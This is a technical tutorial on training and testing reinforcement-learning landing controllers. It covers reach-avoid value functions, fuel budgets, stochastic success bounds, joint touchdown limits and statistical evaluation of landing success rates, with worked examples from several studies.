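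The same difficulty arises when a lander has to fly through a gate above the pad. If the gate is 50 m up and the lander can brake at 8 m/s², it has to pass through at no more than about 28 m/s to touch down at 1 m/s. A policy trained only to reach the gate quickly might arrive at 60 m/s and would hit the ground at 53 m/s or more. An engineer who knows the safe speed can add it to the gate goal. Giving the policy both the gate goal and the touchdown goal lets it find a suitable speed, which is useful when that speed depends on mass, wind or available thrust.

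The touchdown goal still needs to be complete when the policy looks ahead, because touchdown is the last goal in the series and no later goal penalises arriving too fast. Adding an "at rest and upright" goal after it would not help if the simulated legs are rigid.

The version given the next two positions generally learned faster and more reliably than the other version that looks ahead. Serris and colleagues suggest that this is because rewards have to influence decisions over a shorter period and the network receives fewer combinations of goals. They also warn that two positions may be too few in a harder maze. All their experiments used a hand-made planner, and an engineer would have to supply one for a landing as well.

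### A joint goal for a robot arm

The closest example to a touchdown condition comes from a task with no landing. *PolicyIK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an arm with seven joints to move its gripper to a given position and orientation. The gripper has to be within 1 mm and 0.2° of that target at the same time. The basic reward is 1 for every step on which both limits hold and 0 otherwise.

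Like Jiang and colleagues, they use the worse of the two normalised errors, here called ρ, so that progress on one cannot make up for a large error in the other.

The arm would rarely meet both limits by chance from a distant start, so training uses additional rewards. A tracking reward draws the gripper toward the goal, but each of its main parts changes by at most 2 percent of its range over the last millimetre, so a progress reward concentrates on ρ. It gives a bonus for each new best value of ρ, adds a potential-based shaping term and subtracts a small amount when the gripper drifts away from its best. Because this bonus depends on earlier values of ρ, the policy receives the best value so far as an input. The final terms are small penalties for abrupt motion and for approaching joint limits.

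The simulation tests used single attempts at 4,120 tasks absent from training. An attempt succeeded if its average position and angle errors over the last second were both within their limits. The policy succeeded in 93.5 percent of attempts, with median errors of 0.25 mm and 0.04°. Three conventional controllers succeeded in 50 to 56 percent. Most of their failures occurred when a mechanical joint stuck near the end of its range, so the gap is weak evidence about the value of a joint reward.

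A comparison of training rewards is more relevant:

| Training reward | Success | Entered both limits but did not hold them for the last second |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.5% | 2.4% |
| Without progress rewards | 91.7% | 3.4% |
| Without the reward for time within limits | 91.5% | 7.8% |

Each part helped slightly. Rewarding the arm for time within the limits mainly taught it to stay there. Every version kept the tracking reward, so the comparison does not show whether the arm could have learned from the yes-or-no reward alone.

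Liu and colleagues trained the simulated policy with PPO and no relabelling. They then trained a new policy directly on a real arm, using an off-policy algorithm and hindsight relabelling. For steps from the arm's own attempts, they kept the original goal 40 percent of the time, replaced it with a later pose 40 percent of the time, and replaced it with the current pose for the rest. They shifted some of the current poses by about 1 mm and 0.2° to produce examples of very small corrections. The same idea could give a lander target touchdown speeds slightly below those it has already achieved.

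In 60 tests of 25 seconds each, the real arm reached the goal 54 times and held it for the final 5 seconds 43 times. The best conventional results were 48 and 17. Relabelling was one of several aids used in training. A quarter of each batch came from scripted demonstrations, and many episodes started close to the goal. Liu and colleagues did not test the policy without relabelling, so its contribution is unknown.

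Several parts of this design would be wrong for a lander. The goal leaves out velocity, which is acceptable for the arm because a gripper that stays within 1 mm for a second is almost stationary. Episodes end only at the time limit, so that the arm can keep earning its reward for staying. A lander given the same reward for being within its limits near the pad would do best by hovering.

The policy can also earn rewards for new bests at the wrong moment. Suppose a lander brings its worst normalised error down to 0.5 while still 2 m up, then drops and touches down with an error of 3. With the weights that Liu and colleagues used in simulation, it would have earned about 23.6 points for reaching 0.5. The penalty for moving away from that best would be at most 0.6 points per step, and the lander would keep nearly all its progress reward despite the failed landing. Including contact in the goal,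 or basing the reward only on the error at touchdown, would prevent this.

The arm can also recover from errors that would destroy a lander. It starts at rest, can overshoot and come back, and faces nothing like a crash into the ground. Repeated attempts, which a rocket doesn't get, raised the arm's success rate to 98.9 percent.

None of these goal-conditioned experiments involves landing a vehicle. They provide good evidence that relabelling helps robots reach positions and that a policy can learn to meet two tight limits together, but not that a policy can learn soft landings from examples of hard ones. Testing that would require training two landers with the same off-policy algorithm and joint touchdown goal, one with relabelling and one without, and comparing how often each lands within all the limits.

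## Replacing the sum with a best or worst value over time

Every method described so far scores a descent by adding up rewards, even if all but one of them are zero. In 2021, Hsu and colleagues proposed a different score, the *reach-avoid value*, which depends on how close a trajectory comes to a target set and how close it comes to failure before that. Because this value is not a sum, a long stretch of good flying cannot make up for a failure. For an ordinary touchdown condition, it is nearly equivalent to a terminal reward, but it is more useful when the descent also has limits in flight.

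### Two margins and a recursion

Two functions of the state describe the task. The *target margin* l is zero or negative inside the target set and positive outside it. The *failure margin* g is positive inside the failure set and zero or negative outside it. Both work like costs, so lower is better. The value of a trajectory is

$$V = \min_{\tau} \; \max\Big\{\, l(s_\tau), \; \max_{\kappa \le \tau} g(s_\kappa) \Big\} .$$

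For each moment τ, the formula takes the larger of the target margin at that moment and the worst failure margin up to then. The value is the lowest result over all moments. It is zero or negative exactly when the trajectory enters the target set without having entered the failure set first. Anything that happens afterwards doesn't change this.

A recursion gives the same value, working back from the end of the episode:

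$$V(s) = \max\big\{\, g(s), \; \min\{\, l(s), \; V(s') \,\} \big\} ,$$

where s′ is the next state. In the final state, V is the larger of l and g. The best policy chooses the action that leads to the lowest V(s′). A maximum and a minimum replace the usual addition of the reward and the discounted next value.

### A descent worked by hand

For a landing, contact within the limits is the target and contact outside them is the failure. Shankar and colleagues define a good first contact for their simulated quadcopter as a closing speed of at most 0.25 m/s, a distance of at most 0.20 m from the centre, roll and pitch of at most 12° and a yaw error of at most 15°. With E for the worst normalised error, suitable margins would be:

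| | Target margin l | Failure margin g |
|---|---|---|
| In the air | 10 | −1 |
| At first contact | E − 1 | E − 1 |

The 10 means "not landed yet". It must be larger than the margin of any hard landing the designer wants to distinguish from a worse one.

Suppose closing speed has the largest normalised error throughout. The quadcopter slows to 0.15 m/s just above the deck, but the deck rises and they meet at 0.375 m/s. The last two columns show the result if the designer forgets to account for contact and uses l = E − 1 everywhere.

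| Step | Closing speed (m/s) | Contact | E | l | g | V | l without contact | V without contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | No | 3.0 | 10 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.15 | No | 0.6 | 10 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.375 | Yes | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the correct margins, the last state has a value of 0.5. One step earlier, the smaller of 10 and 0.5 is 0.5, which is larger than −1, so the value stays at 0.5 back to the start. This value is positive, so the landing failed. If the quadcopter had touched down at 0.2 m/s, E would have been 0.8 and the value would have been −0.2.

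If l does not include contact, the value at step 1 is −0.4, and the descent counts as a success. The recursion keeps the value from the best moment rather than the last one, so the later hard contact does not change the result.

*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) defines a safe landing as one with position, vertical speed, horizontal speed and tilt within limits and both legs on the ground. One leg usually lands first, so a designer could make g positive at any contact outside the limits and let l require both legs to be down. A hard first contact would then count as a failure even if the vehicle later settled gently, because the formula uses the worst failure margin so far. The rocket in *PyFlyt* needed an extra reward-machine state to store its contact speed, and this maximum serves the same purpose.

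With the margins in the first table, the value of any descent that ends in contact is E − 1, capped at 10. Minimising it is the same as maximising a terminal reward that falls as E rises. The maximum and minimum make a difference when there are also limits in flight. Suppose that tipping past 80° is a failure too, with a margin of tilt/80° − 1. A perfect touchdown then has a value of −0.5 if the vehicle's largest tilt was 40°, and a worse value of −0.1 if it was 72°. Minimising the value therefore favours staying well within the limit, and even a perfect touchdown cannot offset a violation.

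### Why learning needs a discount

A learning algorithm estimates V by applying the recursion repeatedly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, discounting shrinks the error each time, so the estimates settle on a single answer. The undiscounted reach-avoid recursion does not shrink the error this way. For a lander hovering in one place, the next state is the same as the current one, so the equation becomes V = max{−1, min{10, V}}. Any number from −1 to 10 satisfies it, including negative numbers, which would mean success.

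Hsu and colleagues add a discount factor as if the episode had a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step:

$$V_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\max\{l(s), g(s)\} + \gamma \max\big\{ g(s), \min\{ l(s), V_\gamma(s') \} \big\} .$$

For the hovering lander, the only solution is now 10, which is correct.

The discounted value is provably never lower than the undiscounted one, so a discounted value of zero or less means that the vehicle can succeed, whatever the discount factor γ. However, the discounted value can also be positive in a state from which success is possible. Under mild conditions, as γ approaches 1, the set of states with a discounted value of zero or less grows toward the full set of states from which the vehicle can succeed.

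In a long descent this caution is considerable. With the quadcopter's margins, a landing after n steps has the value

$$V_\gamma = 10 - \gamma^{n}\,(11 - E) .$$

A good landing with E = 0.8 after 300 steps has a value of 2.4 at γ = 0.999, which counts as failure. The value is negative only if γ is at least about 0.99994.

Discounting favours shorter flights here too. At γ = 0.999, a failed landing with E = 1.5 after 100 steps has a value of 1.4, so minimising the value selects it over the good landing after 300 steps. The guarantee still holds, since both values are positive, but the resulting policy lands too hard. At γ = 0.9999, the good landing ranks first. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) warn more generally, in their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, that the best control for the discounted value may conflict with the best control for the true value.

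Hsu and colleagues found that starting with a high discount factor of 0.99 made learning extremely slow and that the network could not learn the values well. They instead started at 0.8 and raised the factor during training, halving its distance from 1 after each twentieth of the run.

The guarantee also covers only the exact solution. An algorithm that stores a separate value for every state and action converges to that solution under standard conditions. A neural network only approximates it, and its estimates can be too high or too low.

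### A particle and a lunar lander

Hsu and colleagues compared the reach-avoid value with a sum on a task where a point must reach a box without touching three obstacles or leaving the area. The point always moves upward and can only steer left, right or straight on. The sum had a reward of 1 for each step into the target, a penalty for each step into an obstacle and zero for every other step. They trained each version 50 times.

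Training on the summed reward worked reasonably well only with the right penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy learned much more slowly than with the reach-avoid method. With a penalty of 1, its final success rate was closer to the reach-avoid policy's but still lower, and its paths often passed close to the obstacles. The reach-avoid policy stayed farther away because its value is affected by the smallest gap between the path and an obstacle.

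On a second course, which had two thin obstacles, the sum gave correct results only near the target. Ending the training episode at a collision helped on both sides of the course, but the particle still hit the obstacles in the middle. The reach-avoid policy was correct almost everywhere.

The comparison shows that a sum can be sensitive to its penalty, but the sum had some avoidable disadvantages. In the first test, hitting an obstacle did not end the episode. Ignoring discounting, a particle with a penalty of 0.1 could spend nine steps inside an obstacle and still gain overall from one step in the target. The sum also used a discount factor of 0.95, while the reach-avoid method used 0.9999. At 0.95, a reward 100 steps away keeps only 0.6 percent of its value. Hsu and colleagues did not test a success-only reward with a discount factor near 1 and an episode that ends on reaching either the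 target or an obstacle.

Their lunar lander experiment does not test soft landings or joint limits on position, speed and tilt. The state contains the lander's position, tilt, speed and rotation rate, but both margins use only position. The failure set consists of the terrain and the edges of the screen, and the target is a rectangle in open space, so the lander succeeds by flying into the rectangle at any speed and tilt. The policy still has to take speed into account, because speed determines whether the lander can turn before it hits something.

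Hsu and colleagues tested how far to trust the learned values by comparing the network's predictions with what happened when the policy flew. The false-success rate, for states where the network predicted success but the policy failed, was 20 percent, and the false-failure rate was 4 percent. For two versions of a simulated car, the false-success rates were 6.6 and 7.9 percent. The guarantee against false successes therefore did not hold when a network approximated the values. They propose running the policy forward in a simulator and using that outcome instead of the prediction, which removes false successes as long as the simulator is accurate.

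### Adding a fuel budget

Two landings with the same margins have the same reach-avoid value, even if one burns twice as much fuel. So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a budget z to the state. It starts at a chosen amount and falls by the cost of each step. They also add a flag y, which starts at −1 and changes permanently to +1 if the vehicle enters the failure set. The new target margin is

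$$\hat{l} = \max\{\, l, \; C\,y, \; -z \,\} ,$$

where C is a positive constant. It is zero or negative only if the vehicle is in the target set, has never failed and has not overspent. Avoiding failure and saving fuel have both become part of reaching the target.

RC-PPO trains one policy on many randomly chosen budgets. With a small budget the policy saves energy but may never arrive, while with a large one it arrives quickly but wastes energy. After training, a search finds the smallest budget for which the value is still zero or negative. For a descent that needs 290 kg of fuel, a search between 0 and 400 kg first tries 200, which is too little, then 300, which is enough, then 250, and so on until it closes in on 290.

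So and colleagues tested RC-PPO on six simulated tasks, including a quadcopter in a windy city and a fixed-wing aircraft. Competing methods rarely reached the goal with a yes-or-no reward. With potential-based shaping, the best of them reached it about as often as RC-PPO, but RC-PPO's costs were up to 57 percent lower. The quadcopter controlled by RC-PPO first moved downwind and arrived sooner, using less energy.

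They also asked whether better reward weights would have closed the gap. In a grid search over dozens of combinations, no version of PPO matched RC-PPO's balance of cost and success. A small theoretical example supports the same point:

| Start | Choice | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goal 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A | Goal 2 | 20 | 20 |
| B | Goal 3 | 30 | 20 |
| B | No goal | 0 | 0 |

The lowest-cost way to succeed is to choose goal 1 from A and goal 3 from B. If the score is the reward minus w times the cost, no single w produces both choices, because the first requires w above 1 and the second requires w below 2/3.

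However, the example works only because the goals have different rewards. If each goal earned 20, any positive weight below 2/3 would produce both right choices. A landing reward naturally gives every good touchdown the same bonus, so a bonus larger than the total penalty for any landing would solve the problem, at least without discounting or randomness. The grid search included goal rewards up to 20,000, so its result is probably better evidence that such rewards are hard to learn from than that they cannot express the aim.

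So and colleagues also reduce the distortion from discounting. They prove that a successful trajectory keeps a negative value if

$$\frac{\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma^{T}} > \frac{G}{\varepsilon} ,$$

where T is the longest possible episode, G the largest margin and ε the depth of the margin at success. For the quadcopter with G = 10 and ε = 0.2, this gives the same threshold as before. In their experiments they set l to −300 everywhere in the target set. With that depth and G = 10, a discount factor of 0.99 would be enough for 300 steps. But the value would no longer distinguish a perfect touchdown from one just inside the limits. The combined margin also cannot go deeper than the unspent budget, so a flight that only just stays within its budget benefits little.

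None of the six goals resembles a touchdown condition, because five specify only position and the sixth requires a pendulum to swing through the upright position at any speed. The theory also assumes that an action always has the same result. So and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out varying the simulator's physics between episodes, which Gaudet and colleagues did with mass and gravity. When So and colleagues added noise to the pendulum's controls, RC-PPO still reached the goal every time, but its cost advantage shrank. Without noise, its cost was 35.3, against 92.0 for the best alternative that always reached the goal. With large noise, the figures were 132.9 and 150.2.

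### When the outcome is random

In wind, the same action can lead to different touchdowns, and the recursion has to average over them. The sign of an average no longer shows whether a descent succeeds. With the quadcopter's margins and no discounting:

| Policy | Touchdowns | Average value | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% at E = 0.5, 10% at E = 4 | −0.15 | 90% |
| B | All at E = 0.9 | −0.10 | 100% |

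Policy A has the better value although one landing in ten fails.

One remedy treats the wind as an opponent that always picks the worst gust within known bounds. A negative value then means success in any wind within those bounds, but Ganai and colleagues note that planning for the worst case can make a policy too cautious. The values are also hard to learn. When Hsu and colleagues learned them for a pursuit game between two cars, the false-success rate was 23.3 percent.

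Another remedy replaces the margins with a yes-or-no signal. Ganai and colleagues describe this for avoiding failure. If the cost is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, the recursion gives the probability of failing. For a landing, the same idea gives the success-only reward again, which Hoshino and Nakahira express as an ordinary sum. The value is again a probability, but it no longer includes information about near misses.

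Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, keep part of that information. They set l to −M in the target set, where M is a positive constant, and let it vary above zero elsewhere. The failure margin g is M in the failure set and −M elsewhere. The recursion is

$$V(s) = \max\big\{\, g(s), \; \min\{\, l(s), \; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \,\} \big\} .$$

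Whenever V is negative, the probability of success is provably at least −V/M. For example, if M = 1 and V = −0.7, the probability of success is at least 70 percent.

Discounting makes this bound weak for long flights. A policy that always makes a good landing at step 300 has a value of about −0.05 at γ = 0.99, which guarantees only a 5 percent chance of success. Pan and colleagues therefore divide the bound by the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful flights, where T is the number of steps to the target, and they train a second network to estimate this average. They do not claim that the result is still a guaranteed bound, and an error in the estimated average could push the result above the true probability.

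The corrected estimate can also be much too low, because a failure counts as +M instead of zero. Suppose a lander is one step from contact, with a 60 percent chance of a good touchdown and a 40 percent chance of a crash. The average of the next values is −0.6M + 0.4M = −0.2M, so the corrected estimate is 20 percent. Requiring an estimate of at least 50 percent here would mean requiring a 75 percent chance of success.

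Their algorithm reduces cost in states where the estimate meets the required probability and also tries to improve the chance of success there. In all other states it works only on the chance of success. The most useful test for a landing engineer compares the new recursion with the yes-or-no version. Both used the correction factor and the same amount of training:

| Task | Random noise in the actions | Yes-or-no recursion | Recursion with margins |
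|---|---|---|---|
| Safety HalfCheetah | 10% | 43.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Hopper | 10% | 32.2% | 94.3% |
| PointGoal | None | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| FixedWing | None | 47.1% | 87.6% |

Each percentage is the share of attempts that reached the goal safely. This is good evidence that graded margins help a policy learn, though these goals, too, consist only of positions. With equal training, the new method also succeeded more often than RC-PPO on the two tasks without noise, with 78.5 percent compared with 62.3 percent on PointGoal, and 88.7 percent compared with 74.0 percent on FixedWing.

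On Safety Hopper, required probabilities from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost. At 0.8 and above, cost rose sharply but the success rate hardly improved. Landing requirements usually lie in that upper range, so an engineer will probably need to tune the required probability as carefully as a reward weight.

A required probability of success does not limit crashes separately, because a drone that fails to land may have either crashed or broken off and flown home. An engineer might want the highest chance of landing with at most a 1 percent chance of a crash. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) proves that a policy based only on the current state may not be good enough for problems of this form. In its worst examples, the best such policy has a success probability almost 1 below the best possible. The drone's policy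 might therefore also need to depend on the time or on what happened earlier in the flight.

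## Testing whether the trained policy meets the condition

None of these training methods guarantees how often the finished policy will land within its limits. The return sums reward over the whole episode rather than measuring success at touchdown, and learned values can be far from the true chance of success. An engineer therefore has to fly the policy many times in a simulator and count the landings that meet the limits. This count can still be misleading if the engineer leaves out a limit or checks each limit separately.

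### The test procedure

1. Before training, write down the touchdown condition: the quantities, their limits and how to read the state at contact.
2. Put the check in its own program, which reads recorded flights and shares no code with the reward. Try it on hand-written landings just inside and just outside each limit.
3. Freeze the policy, switch off its random exploration and fly it from newly drawn starting states. These starts must play no part in training or in choosing between policies.
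4. Report the joint success rate as a share of all episodes, the share of landings that met each limit, and the share of episodes that never reached the ground.

The check needs its own code because a reward may deliberately use different limits. In the Delft University of Technology thesis *6-DOF Atmospheric Rocket Landing Guidance using Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Carradori (2024) trained policies to land a simulated 15 m rocket stage. For the first 1,500 of 9,500 training iterations, the reward used limits three times as wide as the real ones. The limits then narrowed until iteration 7,000. Wider limits can help early learning, but a check that shared them would at first count a touchdown at 6 m/s as a success, when the requirement was 2 m/s.

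Fixing the condition in advance also stops an engineer from dropping a limit after discovering that the policy cannot meet it.

A success rate applies only to the conditions tested, so these need to be published too. *Transformer-Based Robust Feedback Guidance for Atmospheric Powered Landing* (Carradori, Sagliano and Mooij, 2025) lists the test conditions for the same kind of rocket. It starts 1,900 to 2,100 m up, descending at 90 to 110 m/s, in air whose density can differ from the model by 10 percent. The policy receives measurements with random errors, typically 0.1 m/s in velocity. In the thesis, Carradori also tested one policy with at least twice the usual spread of starting states. The number of runs that met every limit except vertical speed fell from all 1,000 to 947.

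### A million starts, limit by limit

Jiang and colleagues tested their final LandSpace policy from a million starting states. It met the touchdown condition in 97.39 percent of episodes and reached the ground in 99.53 percent. Another 0.43 percent ended early because the rocket began to climb, and 0.03 percent because it ran out of fuel. The table covers the episodes that reached the ground.

| Quantity | Limit | Landings within the limit | Error exceeded in 1% of landings |
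|---|---|---|---|
| Position, north–south | 5 m | 99.30% | 4.58 m |
| Position, east–west | 5 m | 99.44% | 4.20 m |
| Descent speed | 1 m/s | 98.31% | 1.09 m/s |
| Sideways speed, north–south | 1 m/s | 99.34% | 0.86 m/s |
| Sideways speed, east–west | 1 m/s | 99.39% | 0.83 m/s |
| Tilt, first axis | 3° | 99.49% | 1.98° |
| Tilt, second axis | 3° | 99.57% | 1.40° |
| Rotation rate, first axis | 1.5°/s | 99.55% | 0.67°/s |
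| Rotation rate, second axis | 1.5°/s | 99.55% | 0.65°/s |

Each limit on its own held in at least 98.3 percent of landings. These separate rates do not determine the joint rate, but they do restrict it. If $p_i$ is the share of landings that met limit i, then

$$1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i) \;\le\; p_{\text{joint}} \;\le\; \min_i p_i .$$

The joint rate is lowest if every violation happens in a different landing. It is highest if every failed landing breaks the descent speed limit, which is the limit broken most often. If the violations were independent, the joint rate would be the product of the nine rates. Multiplying by 0.9953 converts a share of landings into a share of all episodes.

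| | Share of landings | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible joint rate | 93.94% | 93.50% |
| Joint rate if violations were independent | 94.09% | 93.65% |
| Measured joint rate | 97.85% | 97.39% |
| Highest possible joint rate | 98.31% | 97.85% |

(The two values of 97.85 percent agree by coincidence. The calculated rates assume that every landing met the mass limit, for which there is no separate figure.)

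The measured success rate is much closer to the highest possible value than to the value expected if violations were independent, so the violations cluster in the same landings. Of 10,000 landings, 215 failed, breaking 606 limits in total, an average of 2.8 each. Independent violations would have caused about 591 landings to fail, nearly all on a single limit.

The last column of the first table suggests why. The rotation rate on each axis stayed below 0.7°/s in 99 percent of landings but exceeded 1.5°/s in 0.45 percent. In nearly half of the worst 1 percent, the rocket was rotating more than twice as fast as in any of the other 99 percent. This looks like a small group of landings in which the rocket lost control. Jiang and colleagues describe such a group, a few episodes in which aggressive steering made the rocket unstable and it came down far from the target.

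The separate rates also limit how much a repair could achieve. Descent speed was outside its limit in 79 percent of the failed landings. Correcting it every time could raise the share of landings that succeed to at most 99.30 percent, because the north–south position would still be wrong in 0.70 percent of landings. The gain might be much smaller if the landings with the wrong descent speed also broke other limits.

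To find out why landings fail, an engineer has to record which combination of limits each one broke. Chowdhury and Joshi do this in their wind study. Of the 3,237 failed touchdowns, 2,677 only missed the pad, while 366 missed it and were too fast both vertically and horizontally. Counting those that hit the pad, 383 touchdowns were too fast in both directions, compared with about two expected if the two speed failures were independent. The policy needs better aim to fix the landings that only missed the pad. In the 366 that broke all three limits, the lander had probably lost control well before contact.

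### A limit missing from the count

The Delft rocket had to touch down at no more than 2 m/s vertically, with a tilt of at most 3° and a rotation rate of at most 3°/s. It also had limits on horizontal position and speed. Carradori called a run "partially successful" if it met every limit except the one on vertical speed. The baseline policy scored 987 out of 1,000 on this measure. But it touched down at an average of 4.9 m/s and never met the vertical-speed limit, so its joint success rate was zero.

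| Controller | Met every limit except vertical speed | Met every limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with extra attitude thrusters | 570 of 1,000 | 570 of 1,000 |
| Learned, baseline | 987 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Learned, with a limit on how fast thrust can change | 1,000 of 1,000 | 67 of 1,000 |
| Learned without mass as an input, before correction | 1,000 of 1,000 | At most 46 of 1,000 |
| The same policy with a thrust correction near the ground | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

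Leaving out the vertical-speed limit reverses the ranking. The conventional controller, which follows a precomputed trajectory, always met that limit, so its joint count is also 570. It looks much worse than the baseline policy in the first column and much better in the second.

The figure of 46 is a calculated bound. For the uncorrected policy, Carradori gives an average vertical speed of 5.99 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.88 m/s, but no joint count. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of values that lie at least a distance d below their average is at most σ²/(σ² + d²), where σ is the standard deviation. The limit is 3.99 m/s below this average, so

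$$\frac{0.88^2}{0.88^2 + 3.99^2} \approx 0.046 .$$

This holds for any distribution, and the real count was probably close to zero.

The correction takes over in the last 3 m. It holds the engine straight and replaces the policy's thrust command with the thrust needed to reach 1 m/s at the ground. From speed v at height h, the required deceleration is

$$a = \frac{v^2 - 1^2}{2h} ,$$

which is 5.8 m/s² at 6 m/s and 3 m. With this change, all 1,000 runs met every limit, and the average vertical speed fell to 0.75 m/s. The average distance from the target rose from 0.98 to 1.76 m, and the rocket used about 11 kg more fuel.

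However, the engine in this test could change its thrust instantly. At 6 m/s, the correction has to raise thrust from about 40 to 54 kilonewtons. Under the limit of 10 kilonewtons per second that Carradori and colleagues set, this would take 1.4 seconds, but the last 3 m take less than 0.9 seconds. An engine with this limit would have to start braking higher up, which would need a separate test. The learned policy that stayed within the limit still touched down at 3.4 m/s on average.

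The published reward probably explains the fast landings. With the weights used at the end of training, touching down at 5 m/s instead of 2 m/s reduced the reward by only about 0.03 points, while reaching the ground added 2.4. Slowing down too early could lose those 2.4 points, because the rocket's minimum thrust is greater than its weight. A rocket descending at 2 m/s would stop after about 1.2 m and then climb. Meeting every limit added a 30-point bonus, but a policy that always lands at about 5 m/s never receives it. When Carradori gave vertical speed more weight in the reward, tilt and rotation got worse.

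### How much a perfect score proves

If a policy fails with probability q, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

If 1,000 runs produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. The corrected Delft policy could fail an average of three times per 1,000 landings and still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 landings without a failure. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs with no failures, and lowering it to 0.01 percent takes about 30,000. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the bound from 0.3 to 0.47 percent.

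The calculation assumes that the engineer has finished all tuning before the test. Carradori chose the 3 m starting height knowing that the uncorrected policy's fastest landing was 9.5 m/s. Reusing the same 1,000 starts for the final count would make the bound too optimistic, so that count would need a fresh set.

With a million episodes, the sampling error in the LandSpace success rate is only about 0.03 percentage points, but that rate applies to one trained policy in one simulator. Training again from a different random seed could produce a better or worse policy, so the engineer should train several and repeat the whole test on each.

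### A success label that dropped the upright requirement

A success check can stop testing the condition it should represent, as happened in the wind study by Chowdhury and Joshi. They dropped the upright requirement for the final training stage and kept the same relaxed definition of success in the evaluation. Removing the penalty for tilt in flight is justified because the rocket needs to lean on its way to the pad, but a rocket meant to stand on its legs still needs a tilt limit at contact.

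The success rate under this label was 96.66 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 96.54 to 96.77 percent. Success depended strongly on the weather, which the simulator scales from 0 (no random disturbances) to 1.

| Weather severity | Episodes | Success under the relaxed label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,218 | 98.84% |
| Above 0, up to 0.2 | 17,059 | 98.82% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 16,936 | 99.08% |
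| 0.4 to 0.6 | 16,825 | 99.01% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 17,097 | 96.32% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 16,865 | 88.07% |

Success fell to 68.1 percent in the strongest average winds, and 105 of the 107 timeouts occurred in the most severe weather band. The overall success rate therefore depends on how often the test includes bad weather.

The confidence interval is only 0.22 percentage points wide, but it is for a success rate that doesn't require an upright landing. With a 10° tilt limit, the rate would be at most 91.8 percent. Among the successful landings, tilt averaged 4.93° with a standard deviation of 2.81°, so by Cantelli's inequality at most 23.5 percent of them reached 10°. The rate of landings that succeed and stay within the tilt limit is therefore at least 74 percent, and is probably much closer to the upper bound.

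Chowdhury and Joshi state that their figure is not an upright-landing rate, so comparing it with another study's rate can mislead. Their still-air study reported 99.98 percent with a tilt limit included, so the difference between the two rates reflects a change in the label as well as the weather. An engineer who relaxes a label during training should keep running the original check and report both results.

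### From symptom to likely cause

The success rate can fall without a noticeable change in the return, even when the reward is reasonable. During most of the final training stage in the wind study, the average return stayed around 9 to 10. After scaling, a good landing earns about 5 points at touchdown and a narrow miss loses about 1.5. A drop in success from 97 to 92 percent would therefore lower the average return by only about 0.3, which is easy to overlook on a noisy curve. Two of the Delft networks had similar returns but touched down at average speeds of 4.9 and 7.6 m/s. Plotting the joint success rate and each part of the reward beside the total return makes such differences visible.

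Recorded flights can then help locate the fault. An early Delft policy hovered low over the ground and drifted away from the landing site. Carradori traced this to a position reward that divided height and horizontal distance by the same 2,000 m, so being 200 m to the side hardly reduced the reward. Dividing each coordinate by its own starting value corrected the behaviour.

A symptom can have more than one cause, so the table pairs each likely cause with a check.

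| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle hovers until time runs out | Positive rewards for each step near the pad, or a crash penalty that shrinks when postponed | Compare the return of a long hover with that of a good landing, and count the steps spent near the pad |
| The vehicle crashes early | Negative step rewards that stop when the episode ends | Compare the return of an immediate crash with that of a complete descent |
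| The return rises but the success rate stays flat | Step rewards that outweigh touchdown, or a reward whose limits differ from those in the check | Plot each part of the reward separately, and run the independent check on saved policies |
| Landings narrowly miss the limit on one quantity | A reward that barely changes near that limit, a competing aim, or too little control over that quantity | Calculate what the last step inside the limit is worth, and test whether a simple controller can meet the limit from the same approach |
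| The policy learns nothing | No early successes, so every episode earns the same return | Count the successes and the different returns in the first episodes, then try starts closer to the pad, a guide controller or a graded terminal reward |
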